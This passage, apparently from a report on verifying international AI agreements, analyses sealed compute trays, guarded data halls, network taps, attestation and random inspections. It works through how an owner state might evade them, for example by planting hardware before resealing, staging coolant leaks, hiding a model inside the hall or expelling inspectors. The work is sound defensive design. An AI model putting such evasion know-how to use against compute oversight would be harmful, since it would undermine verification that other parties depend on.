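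Step 8 involves sending more new keys if every sender uses one session key for all its recipients. Tray 7 held the keys of all nine switch trays, so each switch tray has to make a new key and send it to 18 compute trays. The new tray also sends its own key to the nine switch trays, for a total of 171 messages. If each direction of each connection has a separate key, only 18 keys change. Computers can complete either process in moments, but using separate keys avoids changing the other 17 compute trays' connections.

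Nvidia's software updates the firmware on a replacement tray after installation, so a record signed in step 7 could be wrong an hour later. It would be better for the depot to load the approved firmware before it seals the tray.

### Resealing after a legitimate opening

A sealed rack is most vulnerable just before step 6. Whatever is inside when the sensors record the new baseline counts as normal. If the owner has hidden a small transmitter behind tray 12, the sensors will flag its later removal as an intrusion. Inspectors therefore have to check the contents before the door closes, including the 17 compute trays that nobody planned to touch.

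Nuclear inspectors deal with a similar problem at power reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) commonly seals a reactor's closure between refuellings. The operator opens it every year or two to refuel, and inspectors verify the fuel before they put on a new seal. Inspectors recorded the unique marks inside each of the agency's traditional metal seals before use, then took the seal back to headquarters after removal to compare the marks. The agency also has electronic seals that send light around a loop of optical fibre and record every time the loop opens or closes.

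Nuclear inspectors call an unbroken chain of evidence "continuity of knowledge". If the chain breaks, a new seal can't restore it, so they have to measure the material again. The equivalent for a rack is checking every tray against the membership record.

This practice suggests planning when to open racks and making several repairs each time. It also suggests shortening these openings by putting a simple, cheap numbered seal on each tray. During a repair to tray 7, inspectors can then check the seals on the other 26 trays and open a tray only if its seal looks wrong.

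Nuclear practice is more useful for planning the order of work and the paperwork than for predicting how well inspectors would detect an altered circuit board. Operators open a reactor on a schedule, and inspectors can count its large fuel assemblies, whereas a rack fails without notice and a malicious change to it may be smaller than a fingernail.

Re-enrolment should end with new keys. The enclosure derives a key from its new measurements, inspectors sign a certificate for that key, and the old certificate goes on a public revocation list. Otherwise the owner could copy the old enclosure's records and later present them as current.

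### Broken parts that still hold secrets

A failed tray may be too broken to erase anything. The contents of the accelerators' memory and the session keys are lost soon after the power goes off, but the drives keep their data, and each accelerator keeps the fused secret values that its signing key depends on. Nobody can erase those values without damaging the chip, and a chip with one dead memory module may still be able to sign.

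The inspectors revoke the accelerator's certificate as soon as tray 7 leaves the membership record. After that, the accelerator's signatures no longer count as proof, even if someone repairs it in secret. The depot can issue a new certificate after examining the accelerator.

The owner, by contrast, worries that a rival at the depot will read its model. Lenovo tells customers to remove the drives before returning a tray, but a trained technician should remove the boot drive, and a sealed tray may not allow the drives to be removed. Encrypting the drives solves most of this problem if the key exists only inside the enclosure. The tamper circuit has its own battery, so it can erase the key even when the rest of the tray has no power. The owner could then ship the tray with its drives inside, and no one could read the data on them.

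An owner who still refuses to let a tray leave could destroy it in front of inspectors. Patel and Nishball put the cost of a GB200 rack at $3.9 million, which works out at nearly $220,000 per compute tray, including its share of the networking and storage. An owner could afford to destroy a few especially sensitive trays, but not to do so routinely.

### The cost of a false alarm

False alarms already occur in equipment of this kind. Lenovo warns that a pinched cable on the leak sensor of another of its GPU servers can shut the machine down. A sample log in Nvidia's *Leak Detection* has four alarms for a "large" leak on two compute trays, three of them on the same tray within three weeks. Each cleared in less than two minutes. Nvidia doesn't explain whether they were real leaks, tests or sensor errors, but a real leak would rarely clear that quickly.

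Nvidia responds to such a fault by sending someone to inspect it. If a tamper sensor behaved the same way and its alarm destroyed hardware, nothing would be left to inspect. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to destroy an accelerator, including capacitors that send a surge through the chip and a reactive material that burns it. The capacitors would be fairly easy to add to existing designs, and the damage they cause is permanent.

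An owner would then lose four accelerators to a false alarm on a tray, or 72 to a false alarm on a rack. For an owner with ten racks, that is 0.6% or 10% of the site at once. Sealing compute trays separately would trigger more alarms in total, but at one false alarm per 1,000 square metres of wall per year, a site with 1,000 racks would still lose only about 58 accelerators a year, compared with about 630 if racks were sealed whole.

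Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker has no single point to disable. This makes false alarms more likely. With 20 sensors in a rack, each giving one false alarm per century, about 18% of racks would destroy themselves every year. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent nearly all of these losses if their errors are unrelated, but an intruder who disturbs only one sensor would not trigger the response. Heat, vibration and power cuts can also cause errors in many sensors at once.

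A rack that destroys its own hardware when breached would also help saboteurs. An agent of a rival state could disable 72 accelerators by drilling one hole, without stealing or understanding anything.

A rack-sized wall should therefore erase keys and leave the hardware intact. The rack then stops issuing certificates until inspectors have examined and re-enrolled it. During a three-day wait, a rack would lose 216 accelerator-days and a tray would lose 12, which is inconvenient but recoverable. Erasing keys is enough against a covert adversary. If an agreement also has to stop an overt adversary from using the accelerators, the mechanism that destroys hardware should be at the chip or the tray, where a mistake does less damage.

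### Emergency access after a leak

A coolant leak is the most likely reason for someone to open a rack in a hurry. Nvidia's guide to connecting Mission Control with a building's control system describes a response for each scale of leak. If a compute tray detects a leak, the tray's management controller starts a shutdown timer. If the leak is elsewhere in the rack, Mission Control immediately cuts the power shelves' output, and the building's system opens the circuit breakers and closes the valves for coolant flowing in and out. If a leak affects a row, all the racks in that row are shut down.

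The valves and breakers are outside the rack and work by remote control, so a sealed rack could be made safe before anyone opens it, as long as its leak sensors can send signals through the wall. The tamper sensors also have to tolerate the effects of the leak and shutdown. The rack loses power, coolant stops flowing, and liquid may run down the mesh or change the radio pattern. Without a leak signal for comparison, a tamper circuit could easily register the accident as an attack.

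Staff still have to get in afterwards to drain and dry the equipment, and sometimes immediately, for example if there is smoke. No agreement should make them wait for an inspector. They could break a numbered emergency seal, which triggers the tamper circuit to erase the keys and log the time. The rack would then stay outside the guarantee until inspectors had checked its contents.

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement has a comparable rule for accidents. A state must report without delay if containment has changed unexpectedly in a way that would let someone remove nuclear material. Inspectors learn from the report that they need to check again, but filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing.

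An owner could stage a leak to get the door open. A single leak would gain it little, because the keys are gone and inspectors must check every tray before the rack can sign anything. Repeated leaks would help the owner more, since inspectors would have to check 27 trays each time and might eventually miss something. An agreement could therefore require closer examination, and eventually replacement of the rack, after a set number of emergency openings.

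Giving each tray its own boundary makes leaks much easier to handle. A leak in the shared pipes is outside these boundaries, so staff can clean it up freely. If the leak is inside a tray, they can shut that tray down, remove it still sealed, and send it to the depot, where technicians can find the hole.

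## Guarded perimeters around pods and data halls

Technicians would have to open a sealed wall around a 300-rack TPU superpod almost every day. Petrie and Aarne briefly mention making the whole data centre the boundary instead, as the extreme case of a large enclosure. People then guard the room, record who enters, monitor the cables that leave and inspect the hardware at random. Technicians can keep repairing the machine as long as somebody watches them.

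### Who guards the room

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the kind of room this would require. Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, and pipes and cables pass through it without leaving gaps. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors. Two cleared people must be present at all times, and everyone else, including a vendor's repair staff, needs a constant escort. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked away. The room sits inside further layers of security, such as a controlled area and a perimeter fence.

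RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends purpose-built facilities for running finished models, with restricted physical access, fixed software and data diodes, which are links that carry data in one direction only. RAND thinks operators could build these facilities today with proven technologies, but accepts that the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use.

Both documents are about protecting a model from outsiders, so the guards can work for the owner. Under an international agreement, the owner is the one who might cheat, and a five-minute response achieves little if the owner employs the responders. The walls and mantraps would still be useful, but the guards would have to include people who answer to the other side.

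### A metal enclosure for eight racks

MIRI's study of May 2026 describes a smaller perimeter inside such a facility, around eight Blackwell NVL72 racks (576 accelerators), a group Nvidia calls a scalable unit. Sheet metal covers at least five sides and has doors for maintenance. Cables, water and air pass through ducts with at least two right-angle bends. More sheet metal separates the racks. Filters clean the power lines, and sensors monitor for signals that should not be there. Under each rack is a plate of tempered glass that shatters if someone drills up from below.

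The enclosure is meant to stop the owner from sending data past the monitors on the optical fibres. At the wall, equipment belonging to the other side can convert the light into an electrical signal and back into fresh light, which removes anything hidden in the light itself. The study's design is cheap in large part because it tolerates a concealed leak of a few kilobits per second. That rate is accepted because at 5 kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take more than three years to send out.

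MIRI estimates that the parts for the eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' $32 million price. The steel panels cover 68 m² and weigh about half a tonne, and their raw metal costs less than $450. The power filters are probably the most expensive item and the hardest to price, since manufacturers now make them mostly by hand and to order.

The estimate comes from a three-week study and assumes mass production for AI clusters worldwide. Nobody has built a prototype. A pod that serves finished models would need only a handful of parts to convert the light on every fibre, but one that takes part in a large training run would need hundreds. MIRI estimates that those hundreds would cost a single-digit percentage of the servers' price. That is above the top of the range given for the enclosure, so the range presumably excludes them.

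Guards and inspectors cost extra, and MIRI doesn't price them. The table below gives a rough estimate, assuming three posts, each staffed by two people around the clock. That takes 32 people working 1,650 hours a year each. At an assumed $150,000 per person, they cost $4.8 million a year.

| Guarded site | Price of the racks | Enclosures, one-off cost | Guards, per year | Guards as a share of rack price |
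|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 racks | $32 million | $35,000–150,000 | $4.8 million | 15% |
| 80 racks | $320 million | $0.35–1.5 million | $4.8 million | 1.5% |
| 1,000 racks | $4 billion | $4.4–19 million | $4.8 million | 0.1% |

A big hall would need more than three guard posts, but the number depends mainly on how many doors it has, not how many racks. Guarding is therefore cheap for a large site and nearly unaffordable for a small one, whereas the cost of sealing trays grows with the number of trays.

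### Taps on the cables

Naci Cankaya, who wrote the enclosure study, describes a full verification scheme in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. Seals, PUFs and signing keys may play a part in it, but never as the only defence against tampering. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that hardware is free of tampering by a capable state, so the scheme requires people or cameras to watch the hardware while it is in use. Most of the evidence comes from network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a cable:

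1. Each tap computes hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes.
2. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier, the party that checks the owner's claims. The owner keeps the data itself. A passive glass splitter also gives the owner a copy of everything the tap sends, so the owner can confirm that no secrets are leaving.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to feed the matching data into a small isolated cluster in the same building.
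4. The owner, the verifier and a third party each supply computers for that cluster. These repeat the original computation and release a verdict only if they agree.

Suppose the owner secretly runs a banned model and sends its answers out over the normal cable. The tap records their hashes. If the verifier picks one of those hashes, the owner has to produce the matching data and explain it, but re-running an approved model won't give the same answers.

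This scheme doesn't require a processor that both sides trust, which is an advantage over a guarantee processor. Owners could also add the taps to existing hardware. Cankaya wants a system that takes weeks or months to deploy and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware, ideally less than 1%.

The taps still need somebody to guard them. Cankaya and colleagues, who designed the tap in detail, assume that all traffic passes through it and leave the guarding to others. They haven't demonstrated the tap in hardware. They expect the largest remaining gap to be information hidden in the model's legitimate answers. Better methods for exactly repeating a computation should narrow that gap.

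A tap at the wall also misses hidden work whose results never leave the hall. An owner could train a forbidden model inside and keep it there. To make this harder, Cankaya suggests occasionally filling a machine's memory with random data and then checking that all of it is there, which leaves no room for a hidden model. Clearing a pod this way would take tens of minutes for its fast memory and hours for its drives.

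The scheme has no settled way to tell cheating from malfunction. A hash can fail to match because the owner lied, a bit flipped or the checking software has a bug. If every mismatch counts as a violation, the agreement won't last long, but if the owner can always blame a fault, the checks won't deter cheating. Cankaya says the parties should agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, but doesn't specify the details.

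### Attestation for a whole data centre

Taps show what passes through the wall but reveal little about the machines behind it. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending attestation from single chips to the entire data centre. The operator would combine signed reports from its processors and network chips with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access and door controls whose records they can verify. A third party could then check what the machines are running and who has been near them.

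The cameras could help against relay attacks, which valid signatures alone don't rule out. Footage showing that nobody has touched the tray or its cables since inspectors last checked them is good evidence that the answers come from the right machine. Aarne doesn't make this argument, but it may be the best reason to combine the two kinds of record.

At roughly 200 signed reports per rack, a hall of 1,000 racks would produce about 200,000 reports in each round, so software would have to check them. Somebody would also have to make sure that the video doesn't reveal the owner's secrets.

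The proposal comes from a short talk and is not a finished design. Aarne says it still needs research on protocols and physical security, and it needs precise standards because states can't write an agreement around an unspecified technology.

### What random inspections can find

Guards and cameras will miss things, so all these schemes include random inspections. The chance of finding at least one flaw is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, for n random checks and a flawed fraction p. Suppose the owner of a hall with 1,000 NVL72 racks has altered 18 of its 18,000 compute trays, or 0.1%. Opening 300 trays gives a 26% chance of finding an altered one, and a 95% chance requires opening about 3,000.

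The formula assumes that an inspector who opens an altered tray always notices the alteration. If the inspector notices only a fraction s of the time, p becomes p × s. The table shows the effect when the owner has altered 1% of trays.

| Chance of noticing an altered tray | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 300 |
| 50% | 78% | 600 |
| 10% | 26% | 3,000 |

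Nobody knows what s would be against a state. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* acknowledges that the owner can build a copy of the hall and practise altering it until the owner's own experts can't find the alteration. If inspectors have no method that detects a particular alteration, s is zero and no number of checks will find it.

More thorough methods raise s but cost more. Inspectors can check an enclosure for leaks from outside, open a server, X-ray its parts and compare them with a known good set, or take hardware apart in a laboratory. Destroying ten racks at $4 million each would cost $40 million, and if the owner had altered 1% of racks, the chance of finding one would be only 10%. MIRI therefore suggests destroying selected parts that are cheap to replace and good places to hide something. An owner who can't predict what a laboratory might find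 may also be reluctant to risk tampering.

Inspectors can use the same mathematics before the hardware reaches the data hall. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices at the factory. At that rate, an attacker who slips in 1,000 altered devices has a 63% chance of being caught. An attacker who slips in only one has a 0.1% chance, which matters if the aim is to steal a model rather than train a new one.

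The formula works best for large numbers of small, separate items. Checking a recorded computation takes little work, so inspectors can do thousands of checks a day. But a 1,000-rack hall has only 125 eight-rack enclosures, so inspectors could look over the outside of every one and would need random sampling mainly for the contents.

### A TPU pod in a guarded hall

A guarded perimeter looks well suited to TPUs. A wall around the hall encloses the optical switches and all the links between chips, so it doesn't matter whether Google encrypts those links. Repairs also become routine. At the middle failure rate, a superpod would need about 730 replacements a year. If each took two inspectors four hours, the work would require fewer than four full-time inspectors.

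How hard the outgoing cables are to monitor depends on what the pod is doing. Suppose a TPU 8i pod is running a finished model on its 1,152 chips. If each chip writes 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes about 200 bytes to send, the figures Cankaya and colleagues use for GPU clusters, the pod would send out under 4 gigabits per second, which a tap on a single ordinary cable could record.

A training run that fits inside one 8t superpod is almost as easy. Training data goes in, and a saved copy of the model comes out now and then. If each copy were 10 terabytes and the owner saved one every hour, outbound traffic would average about 22 gigabits per second.

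Guarding a perimeter becomes difficult when a training run spans several superpods. Each superpod has 9,600 scale-out links of 400 gigabits per second, and the chips may use all of them to exchange gradients. Inspectors could tap a random sample of the links, although nobody has yet shown that this works at full speed. They could also extend the perimeter around the whole training cluster. For the 14 or so superpods that Google's Virgo network can join, the perimeter would be a campus fence enclosing about 4,200 racks that draw roughly 200 MW.

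A larger perimeter gives the owner more room to work unobserved. Optical switches can divide a superpod into separate machines without a guard or a tap at the wall detecting it, so a claim about a particular job would still need a signed membership record. The guarded hall can protect that record from tampering.

### When the hardware leaves or the inspectors do

A guarded hall protects a tray only while the tray is inside. If the tray is sent to a repair depot, nobody can tell from the tray itself what happened to it on the way. The same problem exists before delivery, while the hardware is at the factory or on a truck. By contrast, the condition of a sealed tray can be verified anywhere, provided that its seal and keys are intact.

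Aarne and Petrie suggest a registry of chips, with random visits to confirm that each registered owner still has them. Devices could also regularly prove their approximate location and log when they lose power, so that the owner has to explain the gaps. These measures are sensible, but the logs and location checks depend on hardware that the owner can't alter, and the guarded hall was supposed to make such hardware unnecessary.

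*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes checks that don't need trusted chips, such as counting chips by their unique identifiers and comparing a site's power use with what the declared hardware should draw. Counting works well at a door with a mantrap. Comparing power use is less sensitive, because ten undeclared racks would add only 1.2 MW to a hall that draws 120 MW, and ordinary changes in workload could easily hide that.

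If the owner expels the inspectors, the hall becomes an ordinary data centre full of working accelerators. Running at full speed on 8-bit arithmetic, 1,000 Vera Rubin racks would perform 10²⁶ operations, the example limit used earlier, in about 22 hours. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, they would take a little over two days, which is probably less time than other governments would need to agree on a response.

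The designers mostly reply that they are dealing with a covert adversary, and that an owner who expels inspectors or unplugs the taps is no longer acting in secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that the other parties could presume a violation if an owner refuses to cooperate, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation. Aarne and Petrie likewise expect the threat of retaliation to keep owners in a system that only verifies.

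This is a good answer if the other parties can retaliate quickly enough, or severely enough to deter the owner, but not if two days of forbidden training would give the owner a lasting advantage. No arrangement of guards can eliminate that risk, because a state can always remove foreign guards from its own territory.

Hardware that needs regular permission to run can help, because it keeps restricting the owner after the inspectors have gone. The quarterly update that Petrie and colleagues suggest would be too infrequent for a large hall. In 90 days at full speed, 1,000 Vera Rubin racks would perform about 10²⁸ operations, or 100 times the example limit. The permission would have to expire within hours or days, or the guarantee processors would have to enforce the limit themselves. Either way, the trays need enclosures strong enough to stop the owner from removing the guarantee processors.

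### Sealed trays in a guarded hall

Advocates of sealed hardware and advocates of guarded halls recommend much the same combination of measures. Aarne and Petrie start with sealed devices, but they don't expect early enclosures to withstand an owner with unrestricted access, so they add inspections and tamper-resistant cameras. Cankaya starts with guards and taps, and treats seals as a helpful extra layer.

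Guarded perimeters and tamper-evident enclosures each make up for weaknesses in the other. Defeating a good enclosure takes time and delicate tools, which an owner with a private workshop has. In a guarded hall, an attacker has to bring the tools in through the mantrap and use them in front of cameras, or take the tray out past staff who count trays. Seals also protect against bribed guards, who can let an intruder in or look away for an hour but can't restore a broken PUF mesh afterwards.

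If guards and seals each detect 80% of intrusions and their failures are unrelated, together they detect 96%. The failures may be related, though, because a state that practises on a copy of the hall will rehearse getting past both, and one corrupt official might leak both the guard roster and the seal design. Having different parties supply the guards and the seals would help.

Baker and colleagues take the idea of separate layers furthest, describing six that are largely independent: security features built into chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three rely on people and need little new technology. They also suit this problem, because secretly altering hundreds of trays in a guarded building would take many helpers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues warn that it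 will probably still be possible to evade the technical layers until research on them is much further along.

Sealed trays also make the guards' work easier. Inspectors who find an intact seal don't have to open the tray, and a sealed tray can travel to a repair depot without a constant escort. Having guards in turn allows simpler enclosures, without batteries or key-erasing circuits, at least against a covert adversary.

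An agreement could start with guards, cameras and taps around halls full of existing hardware, then require sealed trays as owners replace their racks. Until those trays were installed, the agreement would have little protection against an owner who expelled the inspectors.
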